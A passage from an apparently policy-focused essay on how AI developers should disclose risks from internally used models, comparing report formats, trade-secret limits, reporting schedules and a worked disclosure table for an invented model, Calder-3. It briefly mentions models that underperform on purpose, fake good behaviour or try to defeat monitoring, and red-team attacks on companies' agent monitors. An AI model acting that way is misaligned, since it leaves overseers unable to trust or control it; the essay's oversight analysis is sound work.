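Charnock and colleagues would start with four items that they think combine large benefits with little burden:

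- the behaviour that the company monitors for, and its planned response
- how internal models differ in ability from public ones
- the safeguards on internal models
- the share of changes to its training systems that a human expert reviews, and how

The last item may be the most useful because readers could track it from quarter to quarter. A fall from 90% to 30% would mean that people were checking far less of what goes into the next model.

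Delaney and colleagues organise their guide around two threats: a model that misbehaves on its own and an insider who steals or misuses one. For each, the company reports whether the model or person has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm.

| | Evidence about a model | Evidence about insiders | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Tests of research, hacking and hidden reasoning | How much more an internal model helps with weapons than public ones do | Models improve, and may underperform on purpose |
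| Motive | Tests that offer a seemingly unmonitored chance to misbehave; records of past misbehaviour | Background checks and security violations | Models can fake good behaviour, and vetting can miss a foreign agent |
| Opportunity | Permissions, monitoring and attempts to defeat it | How many people have each kind of access | Controls can fail in ways that nobody foresaw |

The evidence on opportunity is the easiest for an outsider to test. METR lists two three-week exercises for 2026 in which its staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents. A colleague from Redwood Research joined the second exercise. The testers found new weaknesses at both companies.

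Delaney and colleagues would put information about insiders in a confidential annex for the regulator, because describing who can access a model and how the company monitors them could help a thief. This is sensible for the details, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the number of people with access helps outsiders judge how concentrated control over a powerful model is. A company could disclose that 40 people can use the unfiltered version without revealing who they are or how it monitors them.

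The guide also has two rules that would improve almost any risk report. Companies should present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions, and they should explain why any recommended kind of evidence they leave out would be uninformative. Without that explanation, readers can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment.

Its standard for acceptable risk is less convincing, because the company only has to argue that internal use adds no meaningfully greater risk than publicly available AI already does. If each new model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster and then becomes part of the public baseline, ten models could each pass this test and together add a full percentage point.

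Neither format guarantees that its contents are true. Charnock and colleagues concede that a report is hard to verify without access to the models and systems, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a written record can expose them later. That seems optimistic for facts that nobody outside the company will ever see.

### Trade secrets

American law generally protects information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't know it. Calder's training methods would almost certainly qualify, but the dates when its filter stopped running probably would not, because a competitor could do little with them.

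The Constitution gives some trade secrets further protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the EPA disclosing and using the company's data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government must pay compensation if it takes them. But the company had a strong claim only for data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality. An AI statute should therefore specify from the start what officials may publish. Such notice may not be enough by itself, since in 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

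Commercial secrecy is a poor reason to keep information from a regulator or an auditor with a duty of confidentiality. Delaney and colleagues likewise argue that confidentiality alone does not justify a company withholding important safety information from a regulator with the legal authority to see it.

When a fact is too sensitive to publish, developers can often give the public a less sensitive version of it. Calder could report that the share of its computing used to run internal models had risen by half since the last quarter, without disclosing how many chips they run on. Commercial secrets also lose value quickly in an industry that replaces its models every few months, so redactions that protect them should have an expiry date.

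### At release or every three months?

Both California's transparency reports and ordinary system cards come out with a new model. Greenblatt, who wants companies to publish risk reports, thinks this is the wrong time. Companies are already rushing to release, so if the release has to wait for a document, managers will press staff to finish it on time even if the quality suffers. Tying the document to the release also wastes safety researchers' time.

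Second, he argues that most of the risk probably comes from what a company does with its models internally. By the time a model is released, staff have usually been using it for weeks, and someone could already have stolen it. Tying disclosure to release implies that a model is harmless until customers get it, and a model the company never releases may not appear in any report.

Greenblatt would prefer a report every quarter or, failing that, within about a month of each release. If an unreleased model is considerably more capable than the public ones and has been in use for some time, the next report should cover it too. He would let companies wait a few months before disclosing such a model, so they don't have to reveal their plans. He would not require a report before internal use begins, because that would make the rush worse and companies would resist it.

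One reply to Greenblatt adds that requiring assessments before release could encourage a company to keep its most powerful models to itself. Another would have auditors focus less on individual models and more on whether a company has adequate rules about when to test and what to disclose, and whether it follows them. This would avoid the release rush, but the grid operator would still need to know about Calder-3 in particular.

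A deadline at release has the advantage that the company badly wants to meet it. If a quarterly report is late or thin, the company can carry on as usual unless a regulator can impose a penalty. Anthropic tried a compromise with its model Opus 4.6, planning the sabotage report for shortly after the launch.

Anthropic's August report shows the strengths and weaknesses of a periodic schedule. It covered the unreleased Model 2, which a document tied to releases would have missed. But it described the models as of July 15 and, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), came out on August 14. It was therefore already 30 days out of date, the most that Anthropic's policy allows. METR's two reviews followed 67 and 83 days later.

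Greenblatt thinks periodic reports can reasonably use an old model as evidence about a new one if progress is gradual and a company's safeguards could also handle the models it may build in the next six months. But METR estimates that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did until late 2025. At that speed, a six-month margin lasts about three months, the interval between quarterly reports. Greenblatt expects that reports will need to be more frequent if AI speeds up AI research.

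A fixed schedule therefore needs an additional trigger, since the six weeks that Anthropic had Mythos Preview before announcing it could fall entirely between two quarterly reports. Anthropic promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already covered. Delaney and colleagues would give companies 14 days to update the regulator once new facts undermine their earlier safety argument. Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. All three triggers depend on the company noticing the change and admitting it, so a deadline should also run from an event that is harder to dispute, such as the day a new model becomes available to most of the research staff.

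### A schedule for Calder-3

Suppose Calder publishes its threshold on 4 January 2027 and tests Calder-3 that month. Its researchers start using the model on 1 February, and the regulator and the auditor receive a full report 14 days later, on 15 February. The model appears in Calder's quarterly public report on 1 April. Calder releases it on 3 May with a short system card and publishes a complete risk report by 2 June. The table applies these invented dates to the blackout scenario. Unless the table gives another date, the regulator and the auditor receive their versions on 15 February.

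| Level | Public | Regulator | Auditor | Reason | When to reconsider secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Category of harm | Attacks on infrastructure, 1 April | The same | The same, plus any categories Calder left out | An attacker learns nothing from it | Nothing is secret after 1 April |
| 2. Outline scenario | The six-day blackout, 1 April | The same, plus other scenarios Calder considered | The same, plus why it dropped them | Hospitals can buy fuel, but a list of possible attacks could save an attacker work | 1 April 2028 |
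| 3. Threat model | The group's size and skills, the likely warning time, and that the model replaces a specialist at two of five stages, 2 June | The full annex | The full annex, read at Calder's office | The stage descriptions could serve as instructions | 1 November 2027, then every six months |
| 4. Threshold | 40 hours, the test and the planned response, 4 January | The same, 4 January | The same, plus earlier drafts | Early publication stops Calder from quietly moving the number | Drafts: 3 May 2028 |
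| 5. Test results | Both scores, the number of attempts and the testers' hours, 3 May | All results, with samples | The tasks and full records, with the right to repeat the test | Future models could learn the answers from published tasks | When Calder retires the test, or 3 May 2028 if sooner |
| 6. Probability and severity | 0.3% rising to 0.9% a year, 200 deaths and $2 billion, with ranges, 2 June | The same, plus the calculation | The same, plus estimates from staff who disagreed | The calculation refers to the attack stages | 1 November 2027 |
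| 7. Safeguards | The 97% and 81% figures, the lack of protection after a theft, and any time the filter was off, 3 May | The types of weakness and the dates of repairs | The methods that beat the filter, and a chance to try others | Anyone could copy a method that still works | 90 days after each repair; otherwise 1 August 2027 |
| 8. Residual risk | The remaining risk, now including theft, who accepted it and the gist of the objection, 3 May | The full written objection, before release | The same, plus a private interview with the head of security | The objection may describe an unrepaired weakness | 1 November 2027 |

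Power companies and equipment manufacturers don't have a column, but they need to see some of level 3 before the public does. Calder should report specific flaws to them as soon as it finds them, through something like the trusted networks that the Frontier Model Forum proposes.

The auditor also publishes a statement on 2 June. It covers whether Calder supplied everything the auditor asked for, what the public version leaves out, and whether any omission could change a reader's mind about the risk. Calder can correct factual errors and remove the secrets listed in the table, but it can't veto the statement. If the auditor resigns before June, Calder has to announce it.

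Publishing the gist of the objection may lead the head of security to write less candidly next time, or the chief executive to ask for objections by telephone. Calder could let the head of security approve the public wording. In the private interview, the auditor may find out whether anyone else objected but didn't write it down.

Whether material stays secret after its date in the last column should depend on Calder's reason for secrecy. If power companies are still running equipment with the flaw on 1 November, the regulator should extend the secrecy by six months. If Calder's only remaining reason is that a competitor might learn how it assesses its models, Calder should publish the material, because by then its staff will have been using Calder-3 for nine months.
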